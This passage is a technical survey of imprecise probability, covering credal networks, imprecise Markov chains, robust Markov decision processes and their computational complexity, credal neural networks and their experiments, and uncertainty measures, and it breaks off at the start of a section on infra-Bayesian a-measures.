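3. Rain has a prior probability between 0.3 and 0.6. Its lower posterior probability combines the lowest prior with the lowest probability of closure given rain and the highest given no rain. This gives 0.3 × 0.22/(0.3 × 0.22 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.26. The opposite choices give an upper probability of 0.88.

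Under strong independence, the interval was 0.34 to 0.86. The new lower bound is smaller because the algorithm chooses the probability of road closure separately for each history, using 0.7 after a flood with rain and 0.9 after a flood without rain. Both numbers are in the interval for closure given a flood, but under strong independence the agent has to use the same number for both histories.

In a larger tree, each child sends its parent a lower and an upper number for each of the parent's values, and the agent multiplies the numbers from all the children. For a general bet, the agent uses the bisection method described earlier, passing the numbers up to the root for each guess μ. Each guess requires one small optimisation for each row of each table, so for tables of bounded size the running time is linear in the number of variables. Much of the work doesn't depend on μ, so the agent needs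 to do it only once.

The extra freedom can make a probability less precise whatever the agent observes. Suppose the probability of rain is exactly 0.5, and the probability of a flood is exactly 0.3 with rain and 0.05 without. Learning that there is a flood raises the probability of rain to 0.857. Whether the road closed should then give no further evidence about rain, and under strong independence it gives none. Under epistemic irrelevance, the probability of rain widens to between 0.82 and 0.89 if the agent learns that the road closed, and to between 0.67 and 0.95 if it learns that the road stayed open. De Cooman and colleagues identify this as a case of dilation. It occurs because, once the flood is known, the model makes rain irrelevant to the road without making the road irrelevant to rain.

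They also tested random chains of 5 to 100 two-valued variables, observing the last variable and computing bounds on the probabilities of the first. The intervals were on average about 0.3 wider than under strong independence, enough to make many of them useless. The algorithm gives safe outer bounds for strong independence, but they can be very loose when the evidence is propagated against the arrows.

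The method did better at recognising letters in an artificially corrupted text of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. An ordinary model with precise probabilities identified 94 per cent of 7,743 letters correctly. The imprecise model named a single letter in 95 per cent of cases and was right in 95 per cent of those. For the other 374 letters, it returned about three candidates out of 21, which included the right letter 94 per cent of the time. The precise model got only 65 per cent of those 374 letters right, so the imprecise model was good at detecting when the evidence was weak. The imprecise model never took more than a second per letter.

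### Where the two kinds of independence agree

The table compares the difficulty of inference under the two conditions, as reported in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*.

| Network and question | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, latest hidden state | polynomial | polynomial |
| Tree, any question | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
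| Any graph | hard for NP with a PP oracle | hard for NP with a PP oracle |

A hidden Markov model is a chain of hidden states, each with a noisy reading. A typical question is what state a machine is in now, given all the sensor readings so far. For this question, both conditions give the same bounds. The worst distribution for each row depends only on the value of the row's parent, so the freedom to vary it with the rest of the history makes no difference. The fast algorithm is therefore exact under strong independence too.

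This isn't true of every question about a hidden Markov model. In an example with two hidden states, the agent sees the reading attached to the second state and wants the lower probability of a reading attached to the first. That lower probability is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance.

The advantage of epistemic irrelevance also disappears in polytrees, where a variable can have several parents. If the only imprecise variables are roots whose probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1, epistemic irrelevance and strong independence give the same bounds on any event when there is no evidence. The polytree that encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into groups with equal sums has this form, so inference in polytrees is also hard under epistemic irrelevance. When all variables are two-valued, strong independence can be the easier condition, because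 the 2U algorithm then handles polytrees in polynomial time. In 2013 nobody knew of an equivalent algorithm for epistemic irrelevance.

On a general graph, the agent can still write inference under epistemic irrelevance as a single linear program. If a variable's value has a probability of at least 0.2 given some history, the joint probability of the history and that value must be at least 0.2 times the probability of the history, which is a linear constraint. Strong independence would require products of unknowns, which are not linear. But the linear program has one unknown for every joint outcome, so it is practical only for small networks. Algorithms for Bayesian networks don't help, because they require each joint probability to be a product of local ones. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* develops rules for splitting some of these problems into smaller ones, including in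 graphs that aren't trees.

### Imprecise Markov chains

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current one. In an imprecise Markov chain, each state has a credal set of distributions over the next state. Suppose a machine is either good or bad. A good machine stays good with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and a bad one recovers with probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

We calculate the lower probability that a machine in the good state will be in that state two steps later by starting with the last step. The lower probability of ending in the good state is 0.7 from good and 0.2 from bad. Good is therefore the better state to reach at the first step, so the worst case gives it its lowest probability, 0.7. The result is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. The table continues the calculation, with upper probabilities found in the same way.

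| Steps | Probability of good, starting from good | Probability of good, starting from bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.475 to 0.825 | 0.35 to 0.7 |
| Limit | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Thirty steps from a known starting state involve 59 rows of transition probabilities and 2^59 combinations of endpoints, but the backward method solves only 59 small problems. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) proves that the method is exact and that its running time is linear in the number of steps. The intermediate results are lower expectations of general quantities, even when the question is about the probability of an event. An agent that stored only bounds on the probabilities of events therefore could not, in general, carry out the recursion. With two states it could, because bounds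 on events are then equivalent to bounds on expectations.

They also prove that the starting state stops mattering in the long run under fairly weak conditions. One sufficient condition is that after some number of steps, every state has a positive upper probability of leading to every other. The machine meets this condition after one step, and its interval approaches 0.4 to 0.8 from either starting state.

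Small errors in the stored sets don't build up in this example. If the agent stored every interval 0.01 too wide at both ends, the long-run interval would be 0.38 to 0.82 instead of 0.4 to 0.8, however many steps it considered. Caprio and colleagues prove bounds on such errors for processes with infinitely many states, if every permitted transition rule brings distributions closer together by at least a fixed factor.

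*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* distinguishes three readings of such a chain. The transition probabilities may be unknown but constant, they may change from step to step, or they may depend on the whole history. The third reading corresponds to epistemic irrelevance and gives the widest bounds. For the good machine's state after n steps, all three readings give the same answer, because the worst case uses the same endpoints at every step. They give different answers to questions that involve the state at more than one step. The upper probability that the machine is in the same state after three steps as after one is 0.813 if the transition probabilities are constant, 0.815 if they can change from step to step and 0.835 if they can depend on the history.

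The second and third readings are tractable only if the distribution for each state can vary without restricting the distributions for the other states. Planning researchers call almost the same condition rectangularity.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Adding actions and rewards to an imprecise Markov chain gives a robust Markov decision process. The agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a) and has a credal set P(s, a) of distributions over the next state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The agent wants the plan with the highest lower expectation of total discounted reward, which is the maximin rule applied to whole plans.

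Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed in 2005 how to solve this problem by working backwards. The guaranteed value V of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × (min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′))].

An ordinary Bellman equation has the same form without the minimum. Value iteration, the usual way to solve either equation, starts with V = 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 66 rounds are enough to make the error a thousand times smaller.

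Suppose the machine earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. In the bad state, the agent can wait, or pay 0.3 for a repair that works with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows the guaranteed values with γ = 0.9.

| Steps left | Value of good | Value of bad | Best action in bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wait |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.18 | wait |
| 3 | 2.08 | 0.51 | repair |
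| No limit | 5.72 | 4.13 | repair |

With two steps left, for example, waiting in the bad state guarantees 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18, while repairing guarantees only 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.15. With three steps left, a good machine has time to earn enough to justify the repair.

The equation holds if the credal sets are state-action rectangular, meaning that the distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the distribution for any other. Some fixed choice of one action per state is then optimal, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst case needs no memory either. So the guaranteed value is the same whether the unknown probabilities are constant or can change at every step.

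State rectangularity is a weaker condition that allows links between the actions available in one state, but not between states. Suppose the agent can bet on heads or tails, with a prize of 1, and knows nothing about the coin's bias. Each bet alone guarantees 0, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected prize of 1/2, because both bets depend on the same coin. Under state-action rectangularity, each bet would have its own unknown coin, and randomising would still guarantee only 0. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, explains that with state rectangularity and convex sets, the agent may have to randomise but needs no memory.

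### What one update costs

For each state and action, an update must find the lowest expected value of V over a credal set. This is the same problem as finding the lower expectation of a bet, so the methods for single credal sets apply. The table gives the computation required when there are n possible next states.

| Credal set | Finding the worst case | Finitely generated? |
|---|---|---|
| List of k corners | about kn multiplications | yes |
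| Linear constraints | one linear program | yes |
| Probability intervals | sort the next states by value, then one pass | yes |
| L1 ball | sort the next states by value, then one pass | yes |
| Ellipsoid inside the set of all distributions | a formula, about n² steps | not with three or more next states |

An L1 ball contains all distributions whose probabilities differ from those of a central distribution by at most δ in total. The worst case moves δ/2 of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. If three next states have values 10, 0 and 5 and central probabilities of 1/3 each, the expected value is 5. With δ = 0.2, moving 0.1 from the first state to the second lowers it to 4. The update can be computed without listing the ball's corners, which can be numerous: the ball with δ = 1 around a uniform distribution on ten outcomes has 1,260.

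Every update in a round uses the same values V, so the agent can sort the states by value just once. After that, a robust update with intervals or L1 balls takes about as much work as an ordinary one.

The simple formula described earlier gives the worst case over a round ball, and a general ellipsoid also needs one matrix multiplication. If the ellipsoid includes points where some probability is negative, the formula no longer applies, and the agent has to solve a convex optimisation problem numerically.

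Replacing an ellipsoid with a polytope introduces some error. If the replacement changes each lower expectation of V by at most e, discounting limits the change in the guaranteed values to at most γe/(1 − γ), or 9e when γ = 0.9. There is little reason to accept this error when the exact set has a fast formula. A finite list of distributions is most useful for irregular sets with few corners.

### Why planning is hard without rectangularity

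Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that planning is NP-hard for general sets that are not rectangular. Even evaluating a fixed plan is NP-hard for these sets.

The argument resembles the one for credal networks with many-valued variables. A process picks a clause of a logical formula at random and checks it against propositions whose probabilities of being true are unknown but the same in every clause. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise.

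As before, at least one worst case is a truth assignment, so the lower expectation is 0 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Otherwise, the lower expectation is at least 1/m before discounting, where m is the number of clauses. Even a rough approximation would therefore be enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem.

With rectangularity, a proposition could have probability 1 in one clause and 0 in another. The lower expectation would then be 0 for every formula, and the agent could compute it immediately. Rectangularity makes the problem easy because it drops the requirement that each proposition have the same value in every clause.

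Finding the best plan can be hard even when there are few unknowns. Suppose the agent has a short list of k complete models of the environment and doesn't know which is correct. It can find the worst case for a fixed plan by evaluating the plan under each model and taking the lowest result, which requires only k ordinary evaluations. Finding the best plan is harder because the agent's observations are evidence about which model is correct, so its best action can depend on the whole history.

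### What forcing rectangularity costs

An agent can always replace its set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee from this outer approximation is still valid, but it may be far too low.

Suppose a courier can use a drone to send one parcel out and bring another back, earning 1 for each leg that arrives on time. The wind helps in one direction and hinders in the other, so the outward leg is on time with an unknown probability θ between 0.2 and 0.8, and the return leg with probability 1 − θ. The expected total is θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ. The smallest rectangular set containing these models lets the two probabilities vary separately, so both can be 0.2 and the guaranteed expected total falls to 0.4. If a van would earn 0.7 for certain, a maximin agent using the rectangular set chooses the van and gives up 0.3 in expectation to guard against the wind hindering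 both legs, which the original model rules out.

The same approximation determines whether plans stay consistent over time. For any credal set, working backwards never gives more than the true lower expectation, because it allows a different worst case after each piece of news. With a rectangular set, the two are equal. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose we first learn whether the ball is yellow. Working backwards then values the bet on "blue or yellow" at 0 instead of 2/3, because yellow may have probability 0 and, if the ball is not yellow, the bet's worst-case expected value is 0.

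Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maximin agent needs a rectangular set of distributions to update every distribution on the evidence and still keep to its plans. Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and in what order, so a set that is rectangular for one sequence of observations may not be for another. Enlarging the set until it is rectangular is usually easier to compute than committing to a plan or remembering more than the updated set, but for the drone it is also the most wasteful of the three.

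### Exact planning

Value iteration approximates the guaranteed values quickly, but until recently it was unclear how hard they are to compute exactly. Several papers from 2026 address this for state-action rectangular sets.

Policy iteration is the standard exact method. It starts with any choice of one action per state, computes the guaranteed value of that plan, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Asadi and colleagues prove that for a fixed discount factor γ, the number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs, whatever the shape of the credal sets. The worse an action is, the larger the error of any plan that uses it. Because the error shrinks by a factor of γ each round, it eventually becomes too small for the plan to include the worst remaining action, so at least one suboptimal state-action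 pair is permanently eliminated. An elimination takes at most 22 rounds when γ = 0.9, but can take 459 when γ = 0.99. A problem with 100 states and five actions in each therefore needs at most about 11,000 rounds when γ = 0.9.

Each round must also evaluate a plan against the worst case, and the difficulty depends on the shape of the set. Pérez studies polytopes described by constraints, the usual format in practice. The value of a fixed plan is the largest V that satisfies V(s) ≤ r + γΣp(s′)V(s′) for every permitted p. A linear program can express these infinitely many conditions compactly using the dual proofs that bound a lower expectation. Evaluation therefore takes polynomial time, as does policy iteration for a fixed discount factor, and neither needs a list of the polytope's corners.

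If γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, Pérez proves that deciding whether some plan guarantees a given value is in NP, and that a polynomial algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games. These are two-player games on graphs for which nobody had found a polynomial algorithm as of April 2026. With state rectangularity, the same problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

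A stronger goal is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed and each probability can vary by a fixed amount around a central value. The later paper on L_p sets extends the result to L1 balls. Its proof tracks how much probability the current worst-case guess gives to the most harmful next states, and shows that the shortfall keeps halving. A proof that counted the sets' corners would fail, because both kinds of set can have exponentially many.

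*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) improves these bounds and also covers general intervals, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls, which limit how far probability can move between outcomes. It also constructs a single linear program that gives the exact values and all the optimal plans that need no memory. This is surprising because the robust Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions of a minimum over distributions, which is not a linear condition. Zhong and Ye get around this by writing a sequence of policy-iteration steps into the program, whose size is still polynomial for a fixed discount factor.

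The lower expectation over a ball includes a square root, so the value of a state that leads to many others can include a sum of many square roots. Asadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. As of May 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for this second problem, or even whether it is in NP, because the sum and the whole number can be extremely close. A polytope avoids the problem, but this is a weak reason to prefer a finite description, because an agent that needs only a good approximation can use value iteration with the ball itself.

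Most of these results concern discounted rewards. For long-run average rewards and undiscounted total rewards, Asadi and colleagues cite algorithms from 2025 with precision guarantees.

### When the agent cannot see the state

If the agent sees only noisy readings, it can quickly compute bounds on the probabilities of the current state, because this is the question about hidden Markov models for which both kinds of independence give the same bounds. Planning is much harder. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite number of steps with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even when every probability is known. A single distribution is a special case of a credal set, so the robust problem is at least as hard.

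With known probabilities, the agent can at least summarise everything it has seen in one distribution over the hidden states. A maximin agent can't always rely on its updated credal set, because doing so may lead it to abandon the plan that was best at the outset, as in Ellsberg's urn. Committing to a complete plan avoids this, but with two possible readings at each step, a ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 sequences of readings.

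The agent can limit itself to plans with a small memory, such as a table with twenty memory states that gives the next action and memory state after each reading. To evaluate such a plan, it treats each pair of a hidden state and a memory state as one state of a larger chain. With a thousand hidden states, this chain has 20,000 states, and the methods for evaluating a fixed plan apply to it. The result is exact if the worst-case probabilities can vary with the agent's memory. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on the plan's worst-case value.

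## Neural networks trained on finitely generated credal sets

The planning methods above take credal sets as input, but an agent that works from images or sensor readings has to learn its probabilities from data, usually with a neural network. An ordinary classifier outputs one distribution over the possible labels for each input, so it can't show whether a prediction of 60 per cent reflects an ambiguous image or a lack of similar training examples. Uncertainty from ambiguity or randomness is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. A network that outputs a credal set can represent both, because each distribution in the set expresses aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the set expresses epistemic uncertainty.

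### One network for every pair

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training combines a prior over the weights with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each output for a given input and given weights. The result is a posterior, and the network predicts by averaging over weights drawn from it. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio and colleagues replace the single prior and the single likelihood with finitely generated credal sets. Their method has six steps:

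1. The designer chooses K priors. For example, the weights could have normal distributions with a negative, zero or positive mean and a variance of 3 or 7, which makes six priors.
2. The designer chooses S likelihoods, which for a classifier means S network architectures.
3. The computer trains one Bayesian neural network for each pair of a prior and a likelihood.
4. For a new input, each network produces a predictive distribution. All mixtures of these distributions form the credal prediction.
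5. The lowest entropy among the networks measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the gap between the highest and lowest entropies measures epistemic uncertainty. (Entropy is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally probable.)
6. For each network, the computer finds the smallest set of outputs that has a probability of at least, say, 80 per cent. The union of these sets is the prediction region.

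Every network gives the union a probability of at least 80 per cent, so every mixture does too. But the union can be larger than necessary. Suppose one network gives three labels the probabilities 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, and another gives them 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18. The union contains all three labels, although the first two alone have a probability of at least 0.82 under both networks. Caprio and colleagues describe a tighter region but say that finding it would take much more computation.

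Training a network for every combination of six priors and four architectures takes 24 runs, and each input then requires 24 predictive distributions. Caprio and colleagues think that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough, so varying both takes between 4 and 25 runs. They call training a bottleneck and advise users who prioritise computational efficiency to train ordinary networks instead, which is much faster. They consider the extra computation worthwhile in safety-critical applications. They also derive a formula that bounds posterior probabilities directly from the upper prior and the upper and lower likelihoods, but conclude that its assumptions and integrals make it unsuitable for this method.

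### What the experiments measured

All three experiments compare the method with the same baseline, an ensemble that averages the predictions of several Bayesian neural networks into one distribution. This comparison tests whether keeping the predictions separate helps. Caprio and colleagues leave comparisons with non-Bayesian ways of producing prediction sets for later work.

The first experiment is about distribution shift, where test data differ from training data. Caprio and colleagues trained four networks on each of four image datasets and then distorted the test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used 18 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As Gaussian noise increased from low to high severity, their aleatoric measure rose from 0.066 to 0.102 and their epistemic measure from 0.145 to 0.176. The ensemble's aleatoric measure, an average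 variance, fell from 0.065 to 0.055. They call this fall erroneous because noisier images should be more ambiguous.

The results are less convincing for unfamiliar images. On handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 networks' epistemic measure was 0.184, only about a quarter higher than under mild noise, while their aleatoric measure more than doubled to 0.142. The networks had not been trained on digits, so most of the increase should have been in epistemic uncertainty, which reflects a lack of knowledge.

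In the second experiment, networks trained on about 35,000 examples predict the paths of simulated race cars. In the harder test, the networks learned from cars that followed the centre, left and right of the track, then predicted the paths of cars on the optimal racing line. The table shows how often the prediction region contained the car's true position, or its positions at every step of the predicted path.

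| Test | Target | Averaged ensemble | Credal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lines, one step | 90% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Familiar lines, whole path | 90% | 63.8% | 91.4% |
| Familiar lines, whole path | 99% | 93.7% | 97.9% |
| New racing line, one step | 90% | 91.9% | 97.9% |

The improvement for whole paths is large, but the comparison doesn't include the sizes of the regions, and Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the union is broader than the ensemble's region. Enlarging the ensemble's region would also have raised its coverage.

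The third experiment, on artificial pancreas control, tests whether better regions lead to better decisions. Small networks predict a simulated patient's blood glucose, and a controller uses the predicted range to choose an insulin dose every five minutes. The training data contain no meals, but the patient eats during the test. With four networks that differed only in their random seeds, the credal method slightly reduced the time spent at dangerous glucose levels relative to the ensemble, by 2.3, 3.5 and 5.2 per cent for target coverages of 90, 95 and 99 per cent. With four different architectures, the effects were also small, with reductions of 0.5 and 4.4 per cent at 90 and 99 per cent coverage but an increase of 3.8 per cent at 95 per cent coverage.

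### Finitely many networks in place of infinitely many

Caprio and colleagues describe their method as an infinite ensemble that needs only finitely many networks. This is correct for priors if the posteriors are exact, because conditioning the mixtures of several priors gives the mixtures of their posteriors. The claim is also modest, because the infinite ensemble has the same probability bounds as the finite list.

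For likelihoods, the claim holds only if a single architecture describes the whole dataset. If the likelihood can change from one observation to the next, the number of possible sequences of likelihoods grows exponentially with the number of observations, and the trained networks cover only the sequences that use one architecture throughout.

In practice the posteriors aren't exact either. Caprio and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces each posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. For most networks in their experiments, they use the mean-field version, which treats all the weights as independent. This can remove the differences that the credal set was meant to preserve. Suppose two weights have the same means and a variance of 1 under two exact posteriors, but their correlation is 0.8 under the first and −0.8 under the second. The sum of the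 weights has a variance of 3.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. In both cases, the mean-field approximation makes the weights independent, each with variance 0.36, so their sum has a variance of 0.72 and the credal set shrinks to a single distribution.

Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations could all coincide, but consider this highly unlikely in practice. If it happens, they recommend using a different family of distributions or a different measure of closeness. It would be harder to notice if the approximations were only somewhat closer together than the exact distributions. The approximate set may neither contain the exact set nor lie within it, so its bounds are not guaranteed to be wider or narrower than the exact ones.

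The approximation does preserve one guarantee, that the credal set is at least as close to the true distribution as any network in it. But as Caprio and colleagues note, this follows from the definition of distance to a set. It would be true of any list of networks, and it doesn't limit how far the set can be from the true distribution.

The choice of priors is another weakness. In the image and driving experiments, and in half of the pancreas tests, the networks differ only in their random seeds, which Caprio and colleagues count as different priors. If a seed affects only where training starts, the networks all have the same exact posterior, and any spread among them comes from imperfect training. This spread may still be useful, but it doesn't represent uncertainty about the prior.

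Even priors that really differ cover only a small part of the possible ambiguity. Each of the six priors in the example shifts all the weights up, shifts them all down or leaves them centred. No mixture of these priors shifts half the weights up and the other half down with certainty. Including every combination of upward and downward shifts would require 2^n priors for n weights, or more than a thousand for ten weights.

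### Cheaper credal predictions

If much of the spread comes from training, there may be ways to produce it with less computation. The simplest is to use the predictions of an ordinary ensemble's members as the generators of a credal set, as González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. This adds no training if the ensemble already exists, but building an ensemble of five networks still takes five training runs.

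Another option is to share most of the network. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier with a pretrained encoder and five small output heads. Each head estimates the probability of concepts such as "the service was good", and the lowest and highest estimates form an interval. With the smallest encoder, frozen while the heads were trained, the system classified 68.2 per cent of restaurant reviews correctly, compared with 71.1 per cent for an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The system's measure of epistemic uncertainty correlated slightly more strongly with errors than the ensemble's did (0.25 compared with 0.20).

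Storing only an interval for each concept also loses information. Suppose one head gives two concepts a probability of 0.6 each and another gives them 0.8 each. If the final classifier subtracts one probability from the other, the result is zero for both heads, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) starts with imprecise labels instead. If 70 per cent of annotators call an image a cat, 20 per cent a dog and 10 per cent a fox, the image's credal label contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. A network with two heads learns from these labels. The pessimistic head minimises its worst-case loss over the credal label, and the optimistic head minimises its best-case loss. The prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two heads' outputs.

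The worst and best cases have simple formulas because the loss is linear in the label distribution. Suppose both heads currently give cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst case for the pessimistic head puts the free 0.3 on fox, the least probable class, for a loss of 1.05. The best case for the optimistic head puts it on cat, for a loss of 0.51. Finding these cases takes one pass through the classes, so the main overhead compared with ordinary training is the second head.

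Wang and Chau compared this method with an ensemble of five networks and with decalibration, a 2026 method by Hofman and colleagues that also produces a credal prediction from a single network. The table gives accuracy followed by calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and source of labels | Two heads | Five networks | Decalibration |
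|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 50 annotators per image | 87.0%, 2.9% | 87.0%, 4.3% | 84.3%, 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, another network's predictions | 77.2%, 10.6% | 72.7%, 29.9% | 71.0%, 27.8% |
| CIFAR-100, slightly softened exact labels | 79.3%, 2.7% | 80.3%, 9.1% | 76.2%, 3.5% |

The two heads are about as accurate as five networks in the first and last rows, and more accurate in the middle row. The labels may partly explain that advantage. The researchers had deliberately flattened the other network's predictions, and the competing methods learned to match the flattened distributions, while a credal label also allows more confident ones.

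Wang and Chau also bound the expected loss of the average of the two heads, assuming that the true label distribution always belongs to the credal label. The bound includes a penalty for imprecise labels that doesn't shrink as the data grow. If the scores that a head converts into probabilities lie between −5 and 5, and the labels leave 10 per cent of the probability free on average, the penalty is 1.0. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so the guarantee is weak. The bound also doesn't imply that the predicted credal set contains the true distribution.

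A single network can also produce a credal prediction by using belief functions. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to assign mass to sets of classes as well as single classes. Ten classes form 1,013 sets with at least two members, so the method selects a limited number of them before training. It used 20 in one group of tests on CIFAR-10.

### Measuring the uncertainty of a credal prediction

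An agent may want to reduce a credal prediction to a single number, for example to decide when to ask a person for help. The amount of computation depends on the measure. The lower entropy, which is the minimum over the credal set, is easy to compute from a list of generators because a mixture never has less entropy than the lowest-entropy distribution in it. The upper entropy is the maximum over the set and can occur at a mixture, so the agent has to solve a convex optimisation problem for every input.

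Credal Bayesian Deep Learning avoids this optimisation by comparing only the generators' entropies. The true epistemic uncertainty can exceed the gap between these entropies by up to the logarithm of the number of networks, which Caprio and colleagues give as about 0.6 for four networks. That bound is more than three times the gaps of 0.145 to 0.176 in the noise test. In the extreme case where one network is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, both entropies are zero, so the gap is zero even though the networks completely disagree.

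González-García and colleagues propose measures based on total-variation distance. The table applies them to the hexagon from the earlier example.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1 minus the highest lower probability of any outcome | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | half the largest distance between two members | 0.3/2 = 0.15 |
| Lowest aleatoric uncertainty | 1 minus the highest upper probability of any outcome | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
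| Highest aleatoric uncertainty | 1 minus the smallest value that the largest probability can take | 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 |

The agent can compute the first three values by checking the hexagon's corners. The last one requires a linear program, because it occurs at the uniform distribution, which is inside the hexagon. Checking only the corners would give 0.6.

With M generators and K classes, computing total uncertainty takes about MK steps, and computing epistemic uncertainty takes about M²K because the agent compares every pair of generators. An older alternative, the generalised Hartley measure, takes about 3^K steps, or 3.5 billion for twenty classes.

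González-García and colleagues tested the measures on 59 datasets with at most ten classes by letting a classifier reject its most uncertain cases. The table gives the average accuracy over all rejection rates and the time needed to compute epistemic uncertainty for a whole test set.

| Epistemic measure | Average accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 86.8% | 0.004 s |
| Entropy gap, with optimisation | 79.5% | 9.3 s |
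| Generalised Hartley | 87.1% | 8.7 s |

For aleatoric uncertainty, lower entropy was faster than the new measure, at 0.001 seconds instead of 0.323, and equally accurate.

The epistemic measure's speed depends on having a short list of generators. If the agent stores constraints instead, it can find the largest distance by searching for the event with the widest probability interval, but K classes have 2^K events. The measure is also sensitive to individual networks, since one badly calibrated member of an ensemble can determine the largest distance.

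### Guarantees when the data distribution is uncertain

Classical learning theory bounds the error of a trained model on new data from the same distribution as its training data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that has several training sets, each from a different distribution. The learner uses them to build a credal set and assumes that the new data come from a distribution in that set.

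Under this assumption, they bound the model's expected loss on the new data in three cases: a finite class of models that includes a perfect one, a finite class that may not include one, and an infinite class. When the credal set has only one member, these bounds reduce to the classical ones.

Finitely many generators help because a model's worst-case expected loss occurs at one of them. Suppose the generators are the distributions of five training sets with 10,000 examples each, and the learner chooses among 1,000 models with losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 95 per cent, every model's average loss on every training set is within 0.025 of its expected loss. The largest of a model's five average losses is then within 0.025 of its worst-case expected loss. With only one training set, the margin would be 0.023, so guarding against five distributions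 and all their mixtures takes only slightly more data per source.

The new distribution may not be a mixture of the training distributions. The paper also considers a wider set, formed by contaminating each training distribution by a fraction ε. With ε = 0.1 and a maximum loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 0.9 times the highest expected loss on any training distribution, plus 0.1.

Other constructions can leave out distributions already observed in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, one training set contains the values 4, 5 and 6 three times each, and another contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower probability of each value is its smallest positive frequency in any training set. The value 4 therefore gets a lower probability of 1/3, although it never appears in the second training set. The resulting credal set excludes the second training set's frequencies, so the guarantee wouldn't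 cover new data with those frequencies.

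## Infra-Bayesian agents stored as finite lists

An agent whose network outputs credal sets still needs a rule for acting on them over a long series of choices and observations. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions and who choose by maximin. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) reports that Kosoy and Appel learned of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own. They attach two numbers to each distribution so that the agent can update on evidence and still keep to its plan. A finite list of distributions, each with its two numbers, can still describe the agent's beliefs, but the agent needs more information to update the list.

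### From distributions to a-measures

When an agent conditions each distribution in its set separately, it loses two kinds of information. The first is how well each distribution predicted the evidence. The agent keeps both a distribution that made the evidence almost certain and one that made it barely possible, without recording the difference. The second is what the agent's plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. Losing this information makes a maximin agent abandon its plan in Ellsberg's urn.

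An a-measure (short for affine measure) keeps both. It consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ ≥ 0 and a constant b ≥ 0, and it gives a payoff f the value

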